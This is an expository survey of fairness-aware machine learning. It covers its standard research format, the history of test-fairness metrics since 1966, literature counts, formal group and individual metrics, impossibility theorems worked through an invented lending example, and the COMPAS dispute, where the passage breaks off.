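# Fairness-aware machine learning as a research programme: metrics, datasets, optimisers and their limits in use

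## What does a typical fairness-aware machine learning paper do?

Fairness-aware machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to change that treatment by technical means. Most of these models help institutions choose among people, for example to decide who gets a loan, who gets a job interview, or who waits for trial at home. In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) write that thousands of related papers appeared in the five years before they finished it, and that many of these propose an algorithm for making decisions fairer. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, put the number of such algorithms in the hundreds.

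In many fairness-aware machine learning papers, researchers define a numerical measure of fairness, show that an ordinary model does badly on it on one or more public datasets, and propose an algorithm that improves the result, usually with some loss of accuracy.

### From past records to decisions

A bank that wants to predict repayment starts with a table of past borrowers, with one person per row. Most columns hold what the bank knew when that person applied, such as income and existing debts. Another column holds the target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is whether the person repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm searches the table for a rule that connects the other columns to the target. For a new applicant, the rule returns a score, the model's estimate of the probability that this person will repay.

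To turn scores into decisions, the bank has to pick a threshold, the cut-off above which an applicant gets the loan. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive page for lay readers, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt imagine a bank that earns $300 on every loan a customer repays and loses $700 on every default. The bank breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 70%, because 0.7 × 300 equals 0.3 × 700. If its scores are sound, it maximises profit by putting the threshold there. A bank that lost less on each default would set a lower threshold. The whole procedure that turns a person's record into a yes or a no is called a classifier.

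This work relies on two assumptions. The first, which Barocas and colleagues call a "leap of faith", is that an individual's unknown future will follow the patterns in other people's pasts. The second, which the textbook's chapter *Classification* spells out, is that the prediction does not change the outcome. The second assumption often fails in practice. For example, a school that flags a student as likely to drop out, and then gives that student extra help, may make its own prediction wrong.

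Classifiers make mistakes, and fairness research cares about who bears them. Let repayment be the positive outcome. The true positive rate is then the share of people who would repay whom the classifier selects. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default whom it selects anyway. Raising the threshold pushes both rates down, so a lender cannot avoid bad loans without also turning away some good customers. (Where the task is to pick out high-risk people, researchers often label the bad outcome as the positive one, and both rates then change their meaning. The chapter calls this a frequent source of confusion.)

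To study fairness, researchers also need a column for the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age by which they group people when they compare treatment. Deleting that column before training tends not to prevent discrimination, because other columns each carry part of the same information. The chapter's example is browsing history. Visiting pinterest.com correlates only slightly with being female, but a model can combine enough slight correlations to infer a person's sex quite accurately, and it will do so if that improves its predictions.

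Groups can also differ in their base rate, the share of their members for whom the target variable is positive. Suppose an invented bank has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. In group A 60 would repay, and in group B 40 would, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The bank's model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In group A it selects 48 of the 60 people who would repay and 8 of the 40 who would default. In group B it selects 32 of the 40 who would repay and 12 of the 60 who would default.

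| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Selected | 56 | 44 |
| Selected, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Selected, would default | 8 | 12 |

### The standard format

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, summarise the usual procedure. Researchers propose metrics for how far a model departs from some statistical parity that one might expect in a fair world, and then offer algorithms that satisfy some of those parities, or trade them off against utility. Fazelpour and Lipton are critics of the approach, but people who practise it describe it in much the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write the general problem as a single line:

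minimise L(utility) + λ · L(fairness)

The first term measures how badly the model predicts, and the second measures how differently it treats the groups. The number λ sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. At λ = 0 this is ordinary machine learning, and a larger λ allows more prediction error in return for a smaller gap in treatment.

A typical paper follows three steps. The researchers first choose a fairness metric, a number that compares how the model treats groups or individuals. The simplest is the difference between two groups' selection rates. They then train an ordinary model on one or more benchmark datasets, which are public and shared by many papers, and find that the metric shows a gap. Finally, they apply a mitigation method, an algorithm meant to improve the metric, and report how far the gap shrank and how much accuracy (the share of correct decisions)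 the model lost. These two results are normally the paper's main claim. The researchers have settled or set aside the questions of which outcome to predict, and whether an institution should predict it at all, before the first step begins.

### A specimen from 2016

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) is a very clear example of the format. It begins with two objections to demographic parity, the requirement that every group have the same selection rate. First, a lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates matched. Second, where base rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that lends to exactly the people who will repay.

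"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes two replacements for demographic parity. Equalised odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, this means that people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria.

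The researchers use 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published as aggregate statistics. Race is the protected attribute, with four values (Asian, black, Hispanic and white). The target variable is default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on at least one account during the following 18 to 24 months. The data contain only finished scores and their default rates, so the researchers can't retrain the model that produced the scores and can only adjust the thresholds applied to them.

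The paper's example is a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score do not default. If the lender applies one threshold to everyone, then among applicants who would not default, black applicants are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants. The algorithm closes this gap by setting thresholds separately for each group, choosing the most profitable set that satisfies the metric. Equal opportunity needs one threshold per group, while equalised odds needs two, with a lottery for applicants who score between them.

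Each result is a share of the profit that the lender could make with no constraint. A single race-blind threshold keeps 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equal opportunity therefore loses less than a quarter as much profit as demographic parity. Equalised odds loses more than equal opportunity because the score predicts repayment better for white applicants than for the others, and the lender must classify every group as poorly as the one for which the score is least accurate. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a virtue because it shifts the cost of a poor model from applicants to the lender, who, unlike them, can pay for a better one.

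These percentages assume a hypothetical lender with a chosen break-even point, and a broad definition of default. A default rate of 18% on any account corresponds to only about 2% on an individual new loan, and the researchers say they preferred the broader target because it better illustrates the difference between their two definitions. These choices are reasonable for demonstrating the method, but they make the percentages a weak estimate of what fairness costs a bank.

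Hardt and colleagues also describe the limits of their definition. They construct two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the most accurate score uses a person's group directly, while in the other it uses only a feature such as wealth, which happens to differ between groups. Many people would judge the two cases differently, but the joint statistics of score, outcome and group are identical, so no metric that uses only those three can distinguish them. They conclude that neither meeting nor failing their criterion proves whether a score is fair. They recommend using the criterion to find problems that need closer examination, and adjusting thresholds only when better features and more data are unavailable.

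### A specimen from 2026

Ten years on, the format is intact and the mathematics has become more demanding. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, take up a different metric. They want a "yes" to mean the same thing in every group, and a "no" likewise: among the people selected, the same share should turn out positive in each group, and the same should hold among the people rejected. (Many authors use the name predictive parity for the first half alone.)

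Accurate scores do not by themselves ensure that selected borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. Suppose a score of 80% means an 80% chance of repayment in both groups, and the bank lends to everyone who scores above 70%. If most of the selected people in one group score around 95% and most in the other score around 72%, the first group's borrowers will repay more often.

Benger and Ligett's algorithm changes the decisions but not the scores. For each group, it computes every combination of the two shares that a decision rule could produce. It then finds the combinations that all groups can reach and searches the edge of that set for the most accurate rule. Their main claim is that this gives the exact optimum, whereas earlier methods gave approximations or needed stronger assumptions about the scores.

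They test it on three datasets. The first is the Federal Reserve credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, limited to the white and black groups. Without any constraint, the best classifier is 88.19% accurate, and 91% of the white applicants it selects repay, against 79% of the black applicants. With the constraint, the repayment figure is 91% in both groups and accuracy falls to 86.76%. The second dataset is COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk scores from the United States. The third is ACS Income, census survey data from California used to predict whether a person earns more than a fixed amount, with sex as the protected attribute. There accuracy falls only from 81.90% to 81.67%, and the remaining gaps between men and women on new data are below half a percentage point.

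The method therefore does what its designers say it does, but the credit result has drawbacks. Among the applicants whom the unconstrained classifier rejects, 20% of the white group and 13% of the black group would have repaid. Under the fair rule, that share is 23% in both groups. The fair rule also raises the repayment rate of selected black applicants from 79% to 91%, which, by the paper's geometry, requires the lender to give loans to fewer black applicants.

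Other recent papers follow a similar plan but use different mathematics. Liu and colleagues measure gaps in selection rates and true positive rates, and add a new penalty term when training the model. They report that both gaps shrink on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, while accuracy stays competitive. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses the same two gaps with an algorithm that trains many weak models in sequence. Its test datasets are COMPAS again (5,278 people), Adult (48,842 people, with income as the target) and German Credit (1,000 people).

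### The format in the classroom

A tutorial at the 2018 Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency also used German Credit to teach newcomers the same steps. *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml* (Bantilan, 2018) taught participants to measure a gap in the data, compare fairness-aware classifiers with an ordinary one, and assess the trade-off between fairness and predictive power. The tutorial shows that by 2018 the format was settled enough to teach as a standard procedure, though one tutorial cannot show how the whole field trains its members.

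In the data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are labelled low credit risks, and the share is 7.5 percentage points higher among men than among women (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 13.6). An ordinary model trained on these records widens the gap to 9.2 points. Deleting the columns that reveal sex reduces it only to 7.2. A method that changes borderline decisions in women's favour overshoots, leaving women 4 points ahead, and cuts predictive power from 0.62 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A method that first removes from every column whatever can be predicted from sex reduces the gap to 3.1 points with almost no loss of predictive power. Bantilan concludes that some methods trade predictive power for fairness and others largely avoid doing so.

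Bantilan calls the exercise a toy example and warns that the real world is much more complicated. He mentions that other kinds of measure exist, but he picks the difference in average outcomes himself and loads it from the software library with one line of code, so participants do not practise choosing the metric.

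## Where did this format come from, and how much of the field follows it?

Researchers who studied school and employment tests worked out most of the standard format's common metrics between 1966 and 1976. Computer scientists added the public dataset and the corrective algorithm from 2008 onwards. It is harder to say how much of the field now follows the format, because the teams that have surveyed fairness papers counted other things.

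### Fairness metrics before machine learning

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger American employers and by bodies that receive federal money, including universities. Tests for jobs and college places immediately came under scrutiny, and researchers began to ask how to measure a test's unfairness. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work and matches its definitions of fairness to those used in machine learning. The definitions match closely because a test is much like a model. The questions correspond to the columns of a dataset, the score is usually a weighted sum of the answers, and an institution applies a threshold to the score.

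T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in 1966. Under her definition, a test is biased for a group if a single line, fitted to all students to predict college grades from test scores, is consistently too high or too low for that group. Cleary applied this to the SAT, the American college admission test, at three state-supported colleges. She identified black students from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted better grades for black students than they went on to earn, though Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the grades may be more biased than the test.

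Robert Thorndike had raised that worry in 1971, when he objected that Cleary's approach treats the recorded outcome as a perfect measure. He proposed instead that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group, and he was willing to use separate thresholds to achieve this. The invented bank of the previous section, which has equal error rates in both groups, fails this rule. It selects 56 people in group A, where 60 would repay (a ratio of 0.93), and 44 in group B, where 40 would repay (1.10).

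In the same year Richard Darlington expressed each rival definition as the correlation it allows between a fair test's scores and group membership. Suppose group membership correlates with success at 0.2, and test scores correlate with success at 0.5. For normally distributed data, Cleary's definition then allows a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between group and score, and Thorndike's allows 0.2. A third definition, on which group membership has no effect on the score once success is taken into account, allows 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A fourth allows none, which is close to demographic parity. The first three agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in success. Cleary's definition also has the odd consequence that the worse a test predicts success, the more its scores may correlate with group membership while it still counts as fair.

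By 1976 the testing researchers had written down most of the group metrics that machine-learning papers use now.

| Who and when | What must be equal across groups | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Number selected divided by number who would succeed | No common name |
| Cole, 1973 | True positive rate | Equal opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | Share of the selected who succeed | Predictive parity |
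| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | True positive rate and true negative rate | Equalised odds |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Share of the selected who succeed, and share of the rejected who would fail | Sufficiency |

Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 criterion, equal opportunity, is thus the same as Nancy Cole's 1973 criterion. The requirement that Benger and Ligett optimise in 2026 is in the table's last row. Linn, and Petersen and Novick, set out their criteria to explore what fairness could mean, not to recommend them.

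The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to the subject, and Hutchinson and Mitchell find that research on quantitative definitions of fairness seems to have halted straight afterwards. The definitions conflicted, each carried its own view of what a just selection would be, and no statistic could determine which one to use. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen complained that the criteria obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating the disadvantaged. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

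One technical fix did come into use. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank each test-taker only against others of the same ethnic group. The practice became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

### Data mining supplies the dataset and the algorithm

Computer scientists came to the subject from data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that a program extracts from past decisions, for instance that applicants with certain features do not get credit. They showed formally why deleting the protected attributes is not enough. Someone who knows who lives in which neighbourhood, for example, can link a harmless-looking rule to a discriminatory one. Americans call it redlining when lenders turn down whole neighbourhoods in this way.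 The paper used the German Credit dataset, which Bantilan was still using to teach newcomers ten years later.

A year later the same researchers combined all the parts of the format in one paper. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (2009) defined measures of discrimination with tests of statistical significance, tried them on the German Credit dataset, and offered a way to correct the discriminatory rules.

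Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, state the task in a form that is still familiar. The training data contain unlawful discrimination, and the aim is to learn the most accurate classifier whose predictions are free of it. According to the abstract in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, they considered only a protected attribute with two values and a yes-or-no outcome. They worked out the best possible trade-off between accuracy and non-discrimination and surveyed ways of changing the training data.

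*Fairness through awareness* (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, did not follow this format. It gave examples in which equal selection rates are an inadequate standard, and proposed instead that a classifier treat similar individuals similarly. *Algorithmic Bias*, a 2016 tutorial by Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo for the data-mining conference KDD, points to two limitations. The framework assumes that somebody can supply a measure of how similar any two people are, and it covers a given set of people without a way to extend the result to new ones. In 2013 Richard Zemel, Dwork and others brought the idea closer to the format by publishing an algorithm that learns from data and needs no ready-made similarity measure, along with experiments testing it.

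By the time of their tutorial, Hajian and colleagues could teach the procedure as a list of steps. They also name open challenges, including a lack of datasets and benchmarks and the fact that researchers measure utility against training data that may itself be biased.

### Growth after 2016

A workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, known as FAT/ML, began in 2014. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk scores were biased against black defendants, and a public dispute followed. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) described a "recent flurry" of attempts to define fairness, with "wildly inconsistent" terminology. It also noted how much the literature simplifies. For example, a judge can release a defendant, set bail or require supervision, but papers often reduce the choice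 to release or detain.

The field got its own conferences in 2018: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

Most of the papers came later still. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) collected 692 publications on bias in AI by searching databases and following citations. The yearly count rose gradually to 53 in 2021, then jumped to 145 in 2023 and reached 156 in 2025. News coverage may have influenced the topics of papers more than their number. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) found more papers on criminal risk assessment after the ProPublica story, and more on employment after reports in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruitment tool that favoured men. The timing suggests that the stories led to the papers, but does not prove it.

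### What the paper counts can and cannot show

Five teams have counted and classified fairness research since 2024. None recorded what share of it follows the standard format, so that share has to be inferred from indirect evidence.

*(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* (Chien, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) sounds more like an answer than any other study, but it examined only papers with at least one formal definition of fairness and at least one decision process based on a model. It can therefore describe such papers but cannot show how common they are in the field. It started from all 681 papers in the AIES and FAccT proceedings from 2018 to 2022, and 139 remained after it excluded abstracts, non-archival papers and those that did not meet both criteria.

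A paper in the standard format would pass the filter, so such papers make up at most about a fifth of what the two conferences published, leaving aside the papers removed at the start. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because both conferences also publish law, policy and philosophy, and much technical work appears elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues' paper and Benger and Ligett's both appeared at general machine-learning conferences, which Chien and colleagues suggest looking at next.

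Most papers in the sample analysed existing datasets, and few collected new data. In every year but 2020, researchers most often intervened in the training procedure. Of the papers sampled, 89.7% did not define the labels they used for protected attributes. For example, an author might split people into "young" and "old" without giving the ages, or not say whether people had reported their own race or someone else had assigned it. Where a dataset had a third gender category, researchers generally left it out of the analysis. Only 15.9% of papers acknowledged any limitation of a dataset, and 1.4% took steps to address one, for example by adding data.

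Lenders and Oloo searched much more widely, covering Web of Science, the legal database HeinOnline and the two conferences' proceedings. They screened 6,027 results and kept 1,570 papers from computer science and law. They coded these by title and abstract only, since reading them all in full would have taken too long. Papers about classification fell from 64% of the total in 2018 to 46% in 2023. The share focused on a particular domain, such as health or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023.

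Under their coding rule, a paper that proposes an algorithm and tests it on COMPAS does not count as a paper about criminal justice unless its abstract goes further, for instance by drawing on legal experts or the relevant law. One would therefore expect to find the standard format in the remaining 72% in 2023. But that group also includes legal essays on AI in general, literature reviews and pure theory, so neither the 72% nor the share for classification measures how common the format is.

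*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) shows more directly what papers contribute, in this case within software engineering. It reduced 1,722 search results to 95 studies and sorted them by type of solution. The largest group, with 29 studies, proposes methods or algorithms, and the smallest, with 8, proposes metrics. Only 6 of the 95 deal with defining the problem that a system should solve. This fits a field in which most people take the metric and the task as given and work on ways to reduce unfairness. But the mapping excluded evaluations of fairness tools that made no original contribution, along with some benchmarking studies, so papers that only check other people's methods were less likely to be included.

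Nepomuceno and Petrillo also find that work after training is the most common type, with 45 studies. This seems to contradict Chien and colleagues, mostly because the two papers define "post-processing" differently. Nepomuceno and Petrillo count anything done once a model exists, including testing it for bias, whereas Chien and colleagues mean changes to its outputs.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares ideas of fairness in 45 literature reviews from software engineering and 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews define fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed. Nineteen treat it as a formal, mathematical property of a system, and 19 define it as depending on an impartial and respectful process. The human-sciences articles put more weight on history, structural inequality and power. Some of that contrast comes from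 how these articles were chosen, since one criterion for including them was that they criticise engineers' approaches.

The evidence on who does the research is stronger. Chien and colleagues found that 78% of author affiliations were in the United States, as were 72.6% of the datasets with a known country. Shrestha and colleagues, who covered 692 papers from many more venues, found that 48.7% had American first authors. The lower figure suggests that FAccT and AIES are more American than the field as a whole, though the two teams also counted differently. The American share of first authors is highest, at 58.3%, in general work on fairness and mitigation, the category that would include most standard-format papers. The median paper in the collection has 9 citations and the mean is 93.5, so a small number of papers receive most of the citations.

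### Why the format may have lasted

Chien and colleagues' general explanation is that shared norms help researchers in a young field find manageable questions, but later become so ingrained that they limit what anyone asks. This is a plausible interpretation of their counts, but they did not test it.

Some conditions that would favour the format are well documented. Datasets are readily available. A lecture on MPI-SWS's *Discrimination Discovery* course page introduces German Credit as a small dataset used in many papers on discrimination, and likens it to the karate-club friendship network that network specialists analyse repeatedly. Results look comparable because, as Lenders and Oloo note, benchmark datasets exist to standardise how researchers assess performance. Researchers also have familiar methods to beat, such as reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012 and which is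 the most mentioned method in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's sample, appearing in 13 studies. Toolkits were available by 2018, when Mitchell and colleagues cited several software packages.

None of these studies shows that any of this *causes* researchers to choose the format. A toolkit may draw people towards the metrics it contains, or its makers may have packaged what people were already using. The evidence that reviewing habits play a part is weaker still, because the five teams studied published papers and did not look at reviews or rejected submissions, where that evidence would be. Reviewers may prefer a paper with a clear improvement in a table to one that argues about whether a bank should be predicting default at all.

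The older history gives the argument from convenience some support, though a single precedent is weak evidence. One line of testing research survived the collapse of 1976. Its method is to flag any test question that people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering correctly. Test designers still use it. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Neil Dorans, a testing specialist, who says the method is attractive because the analysis is fairly simple and compares each question with the overall score, which the test's producer controls. The profession kept this workable procedure after dropping the issue it could not settle. The standard format is convenient in a similar way, since a researcher can complete it with a public dataset and needs no access to a bank or a court.

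Metrics also have a better justification than convenience, because a team that wants to know whether its system has improved needs something to measure. Some of the software engineers whom Valença and de Souza Santos reviewed argue that fairness has to become concrete before anyone can verify it, and that algorithms "speak mathematics". This does not tell the team which metric to pick, the question on which the testing researchers gave up.

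### The same parts in research on language models

Much of the text that language models generate, such as a short story, has no target variable or threshold from which to compute a false positive rate. Researchers who wanted to keep the format therefore had to replace the fairness metric with a bias score, the table of people with a set of prompts or test sentences, and the mitigation method with a debiasing step.

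In one common design, researchers write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, with one sentence in each pair expressing a stereotype. They record how often the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A model with no preference would do so in 50% of pairs, while a hypothetical model that did so in 650 of 1,000 pairs would score 65%. The researchers might then train the model further on text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, run the same pairs again, and report a fall to 55%, along with any loss on ordinary language tasks. Measuring that loss takes the place of measuring the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

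Other studies score the text a model writes. Lenders and Oloo describe a study by Venkit and colleagues (2023), who had text generators write about people of different nationalities and asked human readers to judge the results. The readers found the texts about Irish people mostly benign, while those about Tunisians were much less positive and focused more on bad events. The nationalities provide the prompt set in this study, and the score comes from the readers' ratings. The remaining part of the format is a way to restrain such models, which Lenders and Oloo considered still largely unexplored.

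This branch has grown fast. Lenders and Oloo found only 13 papers on generative AI among their 1,570, whereas Shrestha and colleagues assign 151 of their 692 to language models and language processing. The second category also includes older kinds of text analysis, so comparing the two counts gives only a rough measure of growth. Shrestha and colleagues believe that general fairness research supplies many of the definitions and benchmarks that areas like this one adopt. They infer this because the vocabulary of general fairness research recurs across the other areas and its papers are the most cited, but they did not trace particular methods from one area to another.

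The substitution also changes what a good result means. A gap in a lending dataset concerns decisions about a defined set of applicants, even if the data are old or flawed, whereas a bias score concerns the sentences that the researchers happened to write, which are a small part of what people can ask a language model.

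## What do the fairness metrics measure, and why can they not all be met?

A group fairness metric compares a share between groups, such as the share of applicants who get a loan. The metrics differ mainly in which people they include. Demographic parity covers everyone who applied, equal opportunity covers only the people who would repay, and predictive parity covers only the people the bank selected. When base rates differ between groups, a bank that equalises one of these shares will usually make another unequal.

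### Metrics that compare groups

Let D = 1 mean that the bank selects an applicant and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay, and let S be the applicant's score. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) is then the share of people selected among those in group A who would repay. In this notation the main group metrics are:

- Demographic parity: P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)
- Equal opportunity: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)
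- Equalised odds: equal opportunity, and also P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)
- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s

The share in the fourth line is the proportion of selected people who turn out positive, which is the classifier's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). Every metric except the last applies directly to the invented bank in the first section.

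| | Group A | Group B | Metric that requires equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of all applicants | 56 of 100 (56%) | 44 of 100 (44%) | Demographic parity |
| Selected, out of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Selected, out of those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | Equalised odds |
| Would repay, out of those selected | 48 of 56 (86%) | 32 of 44 (73%) | Predictive parity |

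The bank meets equalised odds exactly but fails both demographic parity and predictive parity. Judged by selection rates, it lends to too few people in group B, but judged by precision it lends to them too readily, since their loans default almost twice as often as the other group's (27% against 14%). Lending to more people in group B to even out the selection rates would probably lower precision there further, because the bank would have to choose them from 56 rejected applicants, of whom 48 would default.

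Some researchers compare selection rates as a ratio. Hardt and colleagues describe one such test, which its proposers link to the "80% rule" in the legal literature. A model fails the test if one group's selection rate is 80% of the other's or less. The bank's ratio is 44/56, or 0.786, so it fails. With one more loan to group B, the ratio would be 45/56, or 0.804, and it would pass.

Calibration concerns scores, so a table of yes-or-no decisions cannot show whether the bank meets it. The definition above requires only that a given score go with the same repayment rate in both groups. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that rate, so that 80% of the people with a score of 80% repay. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that scores that replaced every true risk r with 1 − r would meet the looser definition while ranking everyone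 backwards.

Even the stricter version allows discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to turn away black applicants. Within each postcode, black and white applicants default equally often, but black applicants tend to live in postcodes where defaults are more common. The bank scores people by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, and it can use them to refuse nearly every black applicant, including many whom a fuller score would have shown to be creditworthy.

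### Metrics that start from individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in the preprint of *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare pairs of people. Somebody, preferably a regulator or a civil rights organisation, publishes a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that states how different applicants x and y are for the purpose at hand. The bank gives each applicant a probability of getting the loan. Individual fairness requires that the two probabilities differ by no more than the distance:

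|P(D = 1 for x) − P(D = 1 for y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Dwork and colleagues require that two applicants' chances of getting a loan differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. An ordinary threshold breaks this condition because it can reject an applicant who scores 69.9% and accept an almost identical one who scores 70.1%, so the bank has to use lotteries near the cut-off. Giving everyone the same chance would satisfy the condition trivially. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the most useful decision rule that meets it, which is a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. They acknowledge that the hard part is finding a suitable distance.

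Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in an imagined world. For someone with recorded features x and actual group g, they require

P(D_A = 1 | x, g) = P(D_B = 1 | x, g)

where D_A is the decision that this person would receive as a member of group A, and D_B the decision as a member of group B. To compute the two sides, a researcher needs a causal model, a set of equations stating which characteristics affect which others. The researcher infers the person's hidden characteristics from the record, switches the group, and recalculates everything that the group affects.

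In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. A car insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge members of that race. The price is unfair because the model leaves out race, the protected attribute. In a linear model, adding race removes the overcharge, because the model can then separate the preference for red associated with aggression from the preference associated with race.

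Nobody can observe the imagined world that counterfactual fairness relies on, in which a person's race or sex is different. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022), a guide for companies, notes that the method rests on strong assumptions that no one can check in practice. It adds that switching race or sex may not mean much, because a person of another race would have had a different life.

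### Why the group metrics conflict

A few lines of algebra show the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Precision is the number of true positives divided by the number of people selected, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. The number of true positives is TPR times the number of people who would repay. Dividing the resulting number of false positives by the number of people who would default gives

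FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In group A the three factors are 60/40 = 1.5, 8/48 = 0.167 and 0.8, with a product of 0.2. In group B they are 40/60 = 0.667, 12/32 = 0.375 and 0.8, and the product is again 0.2. Group B's lower base rate makes the first factor smaller. The false positive rates can match only because the second factor is larger, which means precision is lower.

Suppose the bank also requires 86% precision in group B. If it keeps the true positive rate at 80%, the false positive rate in group B must fall to 0.667 × 0.167 × 0.8, or about 9%, compared with 20% in group A. To keep the false positive rate at 20%, the bank would need a true positive rate of 180%, which is impossible.

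*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that if base rates differ, a classifier with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and equal false negative rates (the false negative rate is 1 − TPR). If the classifier selects at least one person who would repay, all three measures can be equal across groups only when the base rates are equal or when precision is 100% in both groups, which makes both false positive rates zero.

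Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are: calibration in its stricter form, the same average score in both groups for people who turn out positive, and the same average score in both groups for people who turn out negative. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly.

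The core of the proof is short. Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of its members who turn out positive, so the group's average score equals its base rate. If x is the average score of those who turn out negative and y the average of those who turn out positive, then

(1 − p)x + py = p

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With the bank's base rates, the equations are 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. The theorem applies to scores produced by any method, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

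Demographic parity and equalised odds also conflict when two groups have different base rates. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, as equalised odds requires, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR, and the bank's decisions are then no better than random selection.

To avoid the conflict, Kusner and colleagues argue that if group membership affects whether people default, the bank should base its decisions on a different outcome, one that group membership does not cause. This outcome is built from the parts of the record that predict default but do not depend on the group. Its base rates are equal across groups by construction, so the proof no longer applies. The argument is valid, but the bank would have to get the causal model right, and it would be predicting something other than the repayments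 it will receive.

### The COMPAS dispute

These theorems came out of an argument about COMPAS, Northpointe's commercial tool for rating defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Reoffending is the positive outcome here, so a false positive is a defendant rated high risk who does not reoffend. As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica based its 2016 charge of bias on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high risk, and those who did reoffend were about half as likely as their white counterparts to be rated low risk.

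Northpointe responded by showing that COMPAS met predictive parity, meaning that black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Another set of critics, Flores and colleagues, checked calibration and found that COMPAS met it too.
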